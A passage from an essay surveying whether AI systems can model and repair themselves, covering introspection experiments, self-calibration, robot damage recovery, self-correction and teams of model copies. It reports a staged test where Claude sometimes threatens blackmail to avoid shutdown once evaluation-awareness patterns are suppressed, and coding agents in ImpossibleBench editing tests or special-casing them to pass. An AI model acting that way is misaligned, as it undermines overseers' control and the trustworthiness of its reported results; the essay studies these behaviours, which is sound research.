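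Singh and colleagues tested the same concern with a different control. They began the prompt with text such as "You are obsessed with X" and left the activations unchanged. Llama 70B and a smaller Qwen model often called this an injected thought too. Asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and no manipulation, neither model could reliably tell the first two apart. The models may therefore be responding to how unusual the situation is, and not specifically to interference with their activations. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't claim to have shown that models cannot introspect.

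Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough. A model that classifies the mood of a film review uses its own activations, but nobody would call that introspection. A simple rule could also print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network got too large, and its reports would be accurate. For introspection in a strong sense, they require the model to form a representation of another of its own representations. Lindsey set a similar condition and acknowledged that the experiments did not demonstrate it directly. Self-improvement may not need to meet this condition, since even a simple rule is useful if it reports problems at the right times.

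*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections to particular parts of a network. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, certain components in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later components that otherwise push the model to answer "no". Naming the concept depends on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

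The study also shows that the ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without at the stage when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. None of this training was about introspection. Training also seems to hold the ability back, perhaps by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but Gemma also gave false reports in 7.3% of trials. A small trained adjustment produced an even larger gain without adding false reports.

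Measured detection rates also depend partly on the wording of the prompt, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection made one Qwen model more accurate at detecting injections but cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### The J-space

Injected concepts are artificial. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's ordinary activations it can report. They looked for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. To find them, they measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

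J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, so it captures what a pattern generally leads the model to output rather than its effect in one passage. Combining J_ℓ with the step that turns final activations into words gives one pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of these effects.

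Reports depended on the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it said "Rugby". They also split the activations for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

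The model also uses the J-space to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it activates "spider" before answering "8", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". The model's self-reports draw on the same patterns as this silent reasoning, so they have some basis in how it reasons.

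To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required several steps of unwritten reasoning fell to near zero when they removed the patterns from enough layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it then didn't have to hold that working in the J-space.

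Removing the J-space also changed how the model described itself. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, it switched from the language of experience to a flat, mechanical style. The same change appeared when it described an imagined person's feelings, so the J-space supports the language of experience in general, not only when the model talks about itself.

Because so much survives the removal, most of what the model does must happen outside the J-space, where the model has little ability to report on it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote in fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

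In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite an earlier finding that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with the method it used. They note that people are often wrong about their own mental processes too. A system that relied on such an explanation to rewrite its arithmetic would be trying to fix a method it doesn't use.

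Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, according to which a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They distinguish this availability from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and uses it in its reasoning. They find good evidence of availability in Claude, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. One such sign is that the word "damn" becomes active in the J-space after the model fails to suppress a thought it was told to avoid. A self-improving system would need to represent its confidence, its errors, and the limits of its knowledge, and Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the J-space also represents these.

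In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model can report and reason with some representations but not others, but they are not convinced that these form a unified system. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on a Qwen model. He expects the technique to help generate hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms.

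A model studying itself would face the same limits as its developers. An agent with access to its own weights could apply Gurnee's technique to a second instance of itself. But the technique finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and these account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The agent would learn some of what the second instance was reasoning about, but much less about how it did everything else.

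Even so, the technique can reveal something that a record of behaviour would miss. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never does so. But its J-space contains "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the scenario, and when the researchers suppress these patterns, it sometimes threatens blackmail. A model that predicted its own behaviour from its record on such tests might therefore be wrong.

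### Judging its own ability

To fix its weaknesses, a system has to know which tasks it fails at. We can test this by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing its estimate with the result. Its estimates can be good in two ways. Calibration means that its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. Discrimination means that it gives higher confidence to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail.

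A model that attempts ten tasks and solves five is perfectly calibrated if it gives every task a 50% chance, but its estimates don't distinguish the hard tasks from the easy ones. If it instead gives 90% to each of the five tasks it goes on to solve and 80% to each of the five it fails, it is badly overconfident, because its estimates add up to 8.5 expected successes. But its discrimination is perfect, and anyone who knew this pattern could use the estimates to pick out every failure.

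Researchers often measure discrimination by pairing each solved task with each failed one and calculating the share of pairs in which the model gave the solved task higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The ten tasks give 25 such pairs. A model that gives every task the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the overconfident model scores a perfect 1. If it had given one of the failed tasks 95% confidence, it would have got five pairs wrong and scored 0.8.

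Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though in the Claude family both this ability and calibration (how closely estimates match actual success rates) seemed to be improving.

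The same researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which earned it a dollar if it solved the task and cost it a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would make an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses and by the fifth contract was accepting about half, which raised its profits. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could do, and turning down the tasks it was least sure of was enough. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates of success, so their mistakes came mainly from the estimates.

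Models did not reliably judge themselves better as they got further into a task, either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on longer software repairs and estimate their chance of success again after every action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models had become significantly better by the end at telling repairs they would complete from those they would fail. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

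Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks. One instance of a model wrote a solution, and another instance of the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. This is how each model did:

| Model | Average estimate after inspecting the solution | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
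|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low discrimination scores are a more serious problem than the overconfidence. Gemini scored 0.51, which means it was nearly as confident when it failed as when it succeeded. The estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better when the model saw only the task and not the solution, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from what makes the task difficult. In one case, a model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that it would have to know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

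Telling the model to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a confidence of 85%, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The new instruction lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence more on failures than on successes, which hints that it made them better at telling the two apart. It lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on both.

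In GPT's case, a simple statistical correction worked better than the new instruction. The correction uses past results to convert stated confidence into realistic confidence, and it reduced the average gap between the two from 42 percentage points to 1. It requires only a log of estimates and outcomes, which the model or anyone else could keep. But it cannot improve how the model ranks its tasks. If a model hardly discriminates, the correction will give almost every task the model's average success rate, as in the first version of the ten-task example. Poor discrimination is therefore a harder obstacle to finding one's own weak points than poor calibration, which is fairly easy to repair from outside.

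Training may help with both. Binder and colleagues review several studies in which models learned to judge whether they knew the answers to factual questions, and there is some evidence that the skill carried over to new kinds of question. In one of these studies, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also tested whether a model judges its own knowledge better than another model trained to judge it, with mixed but generally positive results. Kaddour and colleagues cite more recent work by Damani and colleagues, who reward models for good calibration during training. It is less clear that such training will carry over from factual questions to long tasks, where success depends on many steps the model has not yet taken. Stronger models have appeared since the programming studies, and they may assess themselves better.

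A model can judge its chances at a task well without introspection, from how hard the task looks for any programmer. For self-improvement, the accuracy of the judgement matters more than its source. The imaginary repair agent in the first section learned from its own records, without introspection, that it had trouble with large jobs.

### How much of the first step holds

The argument's first step was that a system can have an accurate model of itself. Through introspection, current language models have only fragments of such a model, and they lack the parts a self-improving system would need most. They can predict a one-word answer but not how a long task will go, and they can sometimes notice a disturbance without being able to identify it. Their confidence is a poor predictor of where they fail.

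The step looks stronger if the self-model can come from outside evidence. An agent can log its results, adjust its confidence to match them, and run tests on other instances of itself. These methods don't give the agent privileged access to itself, but they may produce a self-model good enough to act on. Introspection could also become more useful, since models learned to detect injected concepts as a by-product of ordinary training and detected them much more often after small changes.

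## Can a machine use a self-model to find and repair its own faults?

The second step of the argument is that a system can use its self-model to find what limits it. Robots have provided the most direct test, because an experimenter can damage a robot's body on purpose. If a robot loses part of a leg, its old way of walking stops working, and the experimenter can check whether it identifies the damage and measure how well it walks afterwards.

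A damaged robot with a self-model can run most of its trials in simulation as it looks for a movement that works. Finding one by physical trial and error usually takes hundreds of attempts or more. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, the computer scientist Josh Bongard points out that a planetary rover can't risk that many, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

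### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that built a self-model. It had eight motorised joints, each with a sensor, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its program started with a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together. The program then narrowed down the possible arrangements, of which there were about 100,000 according to the journalist Weiss.

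1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program produces 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot with its own body plan. It varies them repeatedly and keeps the ones whose simulated tilt best matches the record.
3. It searches for a new movement on which the candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit everything recorded so far.
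5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way to move it forward. The real robot then uses that gait.

The third step gets the most information out of each movement. Suppose some candidates predict that lifting a certain leg will tip the body left, and others predict that it will tip right. Whichever way the robot tips, the result counts against one group. If every candidate predicted the same tilt, the program would probably learn very little from the movement.

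The experimenters tested whether choosing movements mattered by running two other versions of the program, 30 times each. One made 16 random movements and then fitted its models to all the data at once. The other alternated between moving and modelling, but moved at random. All three versions used about 250,000 simulations. The version that chose its movements found the correct body plan more often than either of the others, while alternating without choosing brought no benefit.

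Even the best version produced a correct self-model in only half of its runs, according to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013). In an earlier experiment on the same kind of robot, described in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), the robot held nine randomly chosen poses, and only one run in ten produced a model with all the parts attached correctly.

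A robot that doesn't know its own shape can't measure its self-model's error directly, but it can check whether its candidate models agree with one another. Across the 30 runs, more disagreement tended to go with larger errors, though the correlation was moderate (0.425). The experimenters used the run with the most agreement for the rest of the demonstration, so the later results show what the method could do on a good run.

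With that model, the robot moved forward consistently, throwing its body along somewhat like an inchworm. It didn't travel exactly as far as the simulation predicted, probably because friction is hard to simulate. The experimenters then removed the lower part of one leg. *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience* (Bongard and Lipson, 2014) reports that no sensor could detect the loss directly. But the body no longer tilted as the self-model predicted, so the program began modelling again. This time it kept the body plan and varied only the sizes of the limbs, which made the search easier. It found that one leg had become shorter, and it then produced a new, hobbling gait.

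Bongard and Lipson call this resilience, meaning abandoning a behaviour that no longer works and generating a different one. They contrast it with robustness, the ability to carry on despite noise or change.

The robot was also slow. The researchers allowed 20 minutes of computing between movements, so 16 movements took more than five hours. In Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, Lipson says that some of its self-models included "phantom limbs", which the robot didn't have. Bongard wonders in the same article whether the approach would work for machines with many more than a dozen moving parts.

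### Self-models learned from cameras

Later robots learned their own shape from camera recordings of themselves. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) placed five depth cameras around a robot arm and recorded its shape in 7,888 random poses. They trained a neural network to predict the distance from any point in space to the arm's surface, given the arm's joint angles. The robot can use this self-model to plan a movement around an obstacle by checking in advance that no part of the arm will touch it.

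The same model can diagnose damage. A sudden rise in prediction error shows that something has changed. The program then searches for the joint angles that best explain the shape the cameras now see, and compares them with the angles it commanded. When the experimenters unplugged a motor, the inferred angle for that joint stayed near 90° whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm instead, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the arm's shape must have changed.

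After 50 new observations and about eight minutes of further training, the self-model fitted the altered arm. This was much faster than the 2006 robot's recovery, but the task was narrower. The program had to choose between only two kinds of change, and Chen and colleagues left for later work the cases where both happen at once. They also measured recovery by the accuracy of the updated model. The motor itself was still broken, although a person could now replace the right part without inspecting the whole arm.

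In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their network learned to predict the arm's outline in the image from its joint angles. When they fitted the arm with a bent part, the predicted outline no longer matched the camera's view. After further training on images of the bent arm, the prediction matched the camera's view again.

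*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist that recovered from damage in less than a minute. The wrist senses force from the way its flexible actuators deform. Cutting or melting an actuator changes how much force a given deformation corresponds to, so the wrist's readings become wrong.

Most of the work happens before the damage. The researchers recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged actuators, and trained a network to predict force for a given shape and damage state. From the states the network had learned, they picked 30 that differed widely. After new damage, the program estimates the force as a weighted sum of 30 predictions:

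force = a₁W(P, z₁) + a₂W(P, z₂) + … + a₃₀W(P, z₃₀)

Here P is the actuator's current deformation, zᵢ is one of the 30 damage states, and W is the network's prediction for that state. Only the weights, a₁ to a₃₀, have to change. For a single actuator, the program collected data for 30 seconds and found the weights in another seven. This reduced the sensing error by 87% on average.

The team then put the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch alone. Before the damage, the wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. With one actuator burnt and another cut, it soon lost contact with the surface. After adapting, it again kept contact for 85% of the path.

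To find the weights, the program needs to know the true force, which the wrist's own readings couldn't provide. That force can come from a separate force sensor or from lifting an object of known weight. The arms relied on cameras in the same way, and the 2006 robot relied on tilt sensors. Each of these sources supplied a measurement that stayed correct when the self-model was wrong.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

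A robot may not need to know what has broken. Koos and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its undamaged body and never updated it. Their method, T-Resilience, looks for gaits that work about as well on the real robot as in the simulation. If a leg is broken, a gait that relies on it will do much worse in reality than the simulation predicts, while a gait that holds that leg in the air will do about as well. For any gait c, the gap is

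gap(c) = |distance in simulation − distance on the robot|

The program can measure the gap only by testing a gait on the robot, so it tests a few gaits and estimates the gap for the rest, based on which feet touch the ground at each moment. It then searches for gaits that go far in simulation and have a small estimated gap. In the experiments, it kept a population of 100 gaits, improved them over 1,000 rounds, and tested a randomly chosen one on the robot every 40 rounds, for a total of 25 three-second tests. A whole run took about 20 minutes, most of it spent computing.

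This table shows how far the robot typically walked in three seconds, in centimetres, with its standard gait and with the gaits that T-Resilience found.

| Damage | Standard gait | T-Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 76 |
| One middle leg without power | 26 | 61 |
| End of a front leg cut to half its length | 25 | 45 |
| One hind leg missing | 0 (fell over) | 30 |
| One middle leg missing | 15 | 65 |
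| Two legs missing | 10 | 45 |

Koos and colleagues also tested their own version of the 2006 algorithm on the first three kinds of damage. It never found a working gait, though its runs took about 250 minutes. Sometimes its inferred model of the body was wrong. It also suffered from the reality gap, the roboticists' term for when a behaviour works in simulation but fails on the real machine.

The reality gap seems to have been a large part of the problem, because the 2006 algorithm did badly even on the undamaged robot, where T-Resilience's gaits carried it at least six times as far. A correct diagnosis wouldn't have fixed this, since an accurate body plan still leaves out details such as slipping feet. The 2006 algorithm tests its final gait only in simulation, whereas T-Resilience uses real tests to learn where the simulation is wrong.

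The comparison is limited because the inventors of one method ran it, used a robot with 18 joints instead of eight, and repeated each experiment only five times. It also doesn't show that a robot can do without a self-model, because T-Resilience relies on one throughout, though not an up-to-date one.

The outdated model also helped the robot cope with sensor errors. The robot used an onboard camera to estimate how far it had walked, and a simpler search method sometimes found gaits that made the camera greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the camera's estimates didn't match the simulated distances.

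### When diagnosis is worth its cost

T-Resilience had the most trouble with the missing hind leg. Without it, fast gaits tended to tip the robot over, which made the program discard about half of its 25 tests. The resulting gaits were not significantly better than those from the simpler search. The simulated robot still had a hind leg supporting its back, so the simulation's predictions of which gaits were stable were badly wrong. Koos and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot should first infer a new self-model with the 2006 algorithm, then use T-Resilience to find gaits that work in reality.

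Diagnosis therefore seems worthwhile when the damage makes the old self-model seriously misleading, or when the robot has many different tasks ahead. T-Resilience finds a way to walk forward but would have to search again for a way to turn or climb, whereas the arm with an updated model of its shape can plan any movement it could plan before. The soft wrist needs some kind of diagnosis. Avtges and colleagues point out that methods which adjust only a robot's behaviour can't restore its sense of force, because that requires a model of the system itself.

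If the robot has one urgent task and several ways of doing it, a few well-chosen trials may be enough. The press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) shows a six-legged robot recovering by trial and error, guided by a precomputed map of many gaits and their expected performance. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) makes the trials more realistic by starting each one where the last one left the robot. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests how well soft robots can recover with nine trials and no prepared behaviours.

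The same choice arises in software. If a program gives a wrong result, we can look for the faulty line or try a different program. Finding the line takes longer but may prevent many later failures.

Scientific American describes an experiment in which a robot modelled one of its own programs instead of its body. Lipson and Juan Zagal gave the robot two controllers. The first earned rewards for chasing blue dots of light and avoiding red ones. The second modelled how the first behaved and how well it was doing. When the experimenters reversed the rewards, the second controller left the first unchanged and altered the incoming data so that red dots looked blue and blue dots looked red. The robot adapted after four to ten physical trials, whereas ordinary methods would need thousands.

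### Can language models correct their own answers?

For a language model, the simplest kind of self-repair is to reread an answer and fix the mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to solve problems, review their answers for errors, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

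Some earlier studies found large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same kind of problem rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but fell slightly without it.

A short calculation shows why the help matters so much. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that the model spoils when it revises, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after revision is

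a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 problems right, then revises its answers, spoiling a tenth of the right ones and fixing a quarter of the wrong ones. It loses eight and gains five, which leaves it with 77. If someone tells it which answers are wrong, it leaves the others alone and ends up with 85, even though it is no better at fixing mistakes. Without that help, raising the score gets harder as models improve. At 95% accuracy, a model has to fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

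Models seem to have particular trouble correcting mistakes in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the models failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models apparently could correct these errors but didn't do so unprompted.

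Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, start to correct their own work without being prompted. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model by rewarding it when its final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its code passed tests. Nobody showed the model how to check its work, but during training it began to stop, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though self-correction was not the only thing that changed.

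The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for reasoning models in general. They can correct themselves without outside help while answering, but they learned to do so from an outside signal, the automatic check on their answers during training.

It's harder to provide this signal for work that has no simple answer to check, such as a mathematical proof in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and then assess a proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They trained the verifier on proofs that human experts had graded, then rewarded the proof-writing model both for writing good proofs and for assessing them accurately. After this training, the model could improve its proofs by revising them until it found no more problems. As with DeepSeek-R1, the model's ability to judge its own work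 came from an outside source.

### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent can get an outside signal by running the program it has written. If the program crashes or fails a test, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) found that when models could run tests, debugging their own code raised their accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. On a set of database queries with no tests to run, having the model explain its code and look for mistakes added only two or three points. The tasks also differed, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

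Kaddour and colleagues found that even more capable models judge their finished repairs poorly without tests. An agent that has to decide by inspection whether its repair is finished will often stop too early.

A failed test shows that something is wrong but often doesn't show what. Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked GPT-4 to repair programs that had failed their tests. About a third of its repairs succeeded when it explained the fault itself, and just over half succeeded when human programmers explained it. Like the damaged robot, GPT-4 often needed to know what was wrong before it could fix it.

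### Repairing an answer, a scaffold or the weights

An agent that debugs a program it wrote repairs its output, but the agent itself may still have the same fault. Suppose an agent that handles invoices reads the German figure "1.250" as 1.25 instead of 1,250. It could repair this error at three levels.

If the total on a German invoice doesn't match the payment, the agent can correct its answer by rereading the figure and entering the right amount. But the correction disappears with the agent's temporary state, so another copy will make the same mistake on the next German invoice.

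The agent can also fix its scaffold, for example by adding a tool that checks which country an invoice comes from before reading the numbers. This change lasts, so a badly written tool might make the agent keep misreading American invoices that it used to handle correctly. The agent therefore has to test the change on both kinds of invoice. The section on rewriting discusses whether agents can reliably make such changes to their own code.

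The third option is to change the weights by training the model on correctly read invoices. This could affect everything the model does, including tasks unrelated to invoices. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, for example, its predictions about itself changed too. A test set of only invoices would miss side effects like this.

A self-model would help the agent choose between these repairs. The misreading might come from the model or from a tool that strips out punctuation before the number reaches the model. The agent could test this by giving the original text directly to another instance of the model. If that instance reads the figure correctly, the fault is probably in the tool. The robot arm distinguished a broken motor from a change of shape in a similar way. The agent can do this without introspection if it has an accurate account of its parts and a way to test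 them separately.

### Networks that compensate without a self-model

Neural networks can also make up for damage without diagnosing it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off individual layers of a language model while it was recalling facts. When they removed one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later layer often contributed more to the answer and made up part of the loss. This happened even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts.

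Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this compensation is incomplete and varies a lot from one input to another. Some of it occurs because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before choosing its next word. Removing one component can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains. This restored up to about 30% of the removed component's direct effect on the answer. The network has no representation of itself as damaged and its weights don't change, so in Bongard and Lipson's terms it is robust rather than resilient.

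Compensation of this kind could mislead an agent building a self-model. The obvious way to learn what a component does is to switch it off in a second instance of itself and see what changes. If later layers make up for the loss, the component will look less important than it is. The agent would have to measure how the rest of the network responded as well as whether the final answer changed.

### Finding an independent signal

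The robots could repair themselves because their sensors showed when their self-models were wrong. A tilt sensor responds to gravity, whatever the self-model predicts. Software doesn't have an independent check like this for every task. When a model reviews its own answer, it uses the same weights that produced the answer, so the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it.

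Running tests doesn't always solve this problem. For example, a user might ask an agent for a program that counts the days between two dates, and the agent might wrongly assume that both dates should count. If it writes its own tests, it will probably build the same assumption into them, and the program will pass every test even though its answers are always one day too high. A test from the user, or a comparison with a calendar program that somebody else wrote, would reveal the error.

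The agent may also be able to interfere with the signal. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating them. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Agents edited the tests, for example, or wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated this behaviour, but it also removed the error messages they would have used to make honest repairs.

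The six-legged robot had a similar problem when the simpler search found gaits that its camera measured incorrectly. T-Resilience solved it by comparing the camera's estimate with a second one that had different weaknesses. Developers can similarly let a coding agent work with one set of tests and judge the result with another that it can't access. Someone has to write the second set, though, and many of the tasks people give to agents don't have one.

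## What does an AI gain by running a team of copies of itself?

The third step of the argument is that copies let a system apply more thought to a problem than one run can. Writers often call this emulation. Hall, for example, imagines a machine that emulates the whole scientific community. The word "emulation" can mean three different things.

The simplest way for an AI to get more work done is to run more copies of itself on more hardware. Ten copies on ten computers can do ten times as much work in an hour as one copy, at about ten times the cost.

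A single copy can also play several roles in turn. For example, a model might write a program, reread it as a critic, and then revise it. This needs no extra hardware, but it takes longer, and the critic works with the programmer's assumptions still in its memory.

A system can also simulate other minds inside itself, as a chess player does when working out a rival's reply. In principle, it could simulate a team of copies of itself this way.

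### The limit on fixed hardware

A simulated team can't do more work than the machine it runs on. Suppose a system uses all of a computer that performs a billion steps per second. If it simulates n copies of itself at equal speeds, and each simulated step takes at least one real step, then

speed of each copy ≤ speed of the original / n

Ten simulated copies would each run at most 100 million steps per second, and fewer in practice because the computer also has to keep track of the simulation. Together they take no more steps than the original could have taken alone. If they do better than the original, it must be because they organise the work better, try more varied approaches, or check one another.

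This limit applies once the chips are fully used. A single copy often leaves much of a chip idle because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, so an operator can run several copies on the same chips with little loss of speed.

Even with extra hardware, some work has to happen in order. If one hour of a ten-hour job consists of steps that must be done one after another, the job takes at least an hour, however many copies work on it. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expects the returns from adding copies to be roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the team would add about the same benefit.

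### The case for copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Copying the software would copy the person's skills, so training one person could produce thousands of trained workers.

An employer could save the worker's state when they were most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would be tired or bored, and Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Thousands of copies could also study the same subject by different methods, and the most successful copy would become the template for the next generation.

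The copies would start with the same motives, which would make them easier to trust. An employer could test the saved version thoroughly and know what each new copy would be like. Experience might later change a copy's values, so Shulman imagines "superorganisms", groups whose members agree to be deleted before they drift far from the original.

Language models already work a little like this, since every new conversation starts from the same weights. But these copies can still have conflicting aims, because their goals also depend on their instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test, inspired by behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use, in which three instances of one Claude model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none had any information that the others existed. Turchin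 warns that copies of a more advanced AI might fight one another, and suggests that the original would need a control system that it does not copy.

Dividing the work is also harder for copies because they all start with the same knowledge. Suppose a software mind as able as von Neumann's wants to build a chemical factory. Twelve copies would all be good at mathematics, but none would know accounting or chemical engineering. They could each spend three months learning a different field and then work together. One mind would need three years to learn all twelve fields, but it might design a better factory, because it could see connections that the specialists wouldn't think to mention to one another. The better choice depends on how urgent the factory is and how tightly its parts are linked.

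This matters less for language models, since training gives every copy some knowledge of every field. The copies can still usefully divide the reading. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that a team can split up material that would exceed a single agent's limits. But the team's members then have to wait for the slowest one and may make conflicting changes to shared work.

### Voting and shared errors

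One way to use copies is to give them all the same question and take a vote. Suppose eleven copies answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least six are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of eleven. This comes to about 75%, so the vote is much more reliable than any single copy.

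However, copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all eleven share one source of error and give the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time. The vote then adds nothing in that half of cases, and its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 75% ≈ 68%

Adding copies helps only in the half of cases where the copies err independently. With 101 copies, the vote would be right about 98% of the time if all their errors were independent, but only 79% of the time with the shared errors. No number of copies can raise the vote's accuracy above 80%.

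Voting can also lower accuracy. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven independent copies is right 25% of the time.

Copies are more useful when someone can check their answers. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof. Among 300 independent copies, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A vote would be useless because most copies would fail, but a proof checker can pick out the correct proof. We should therefore expect large teams to do best on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

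### Comparisons with a single agent

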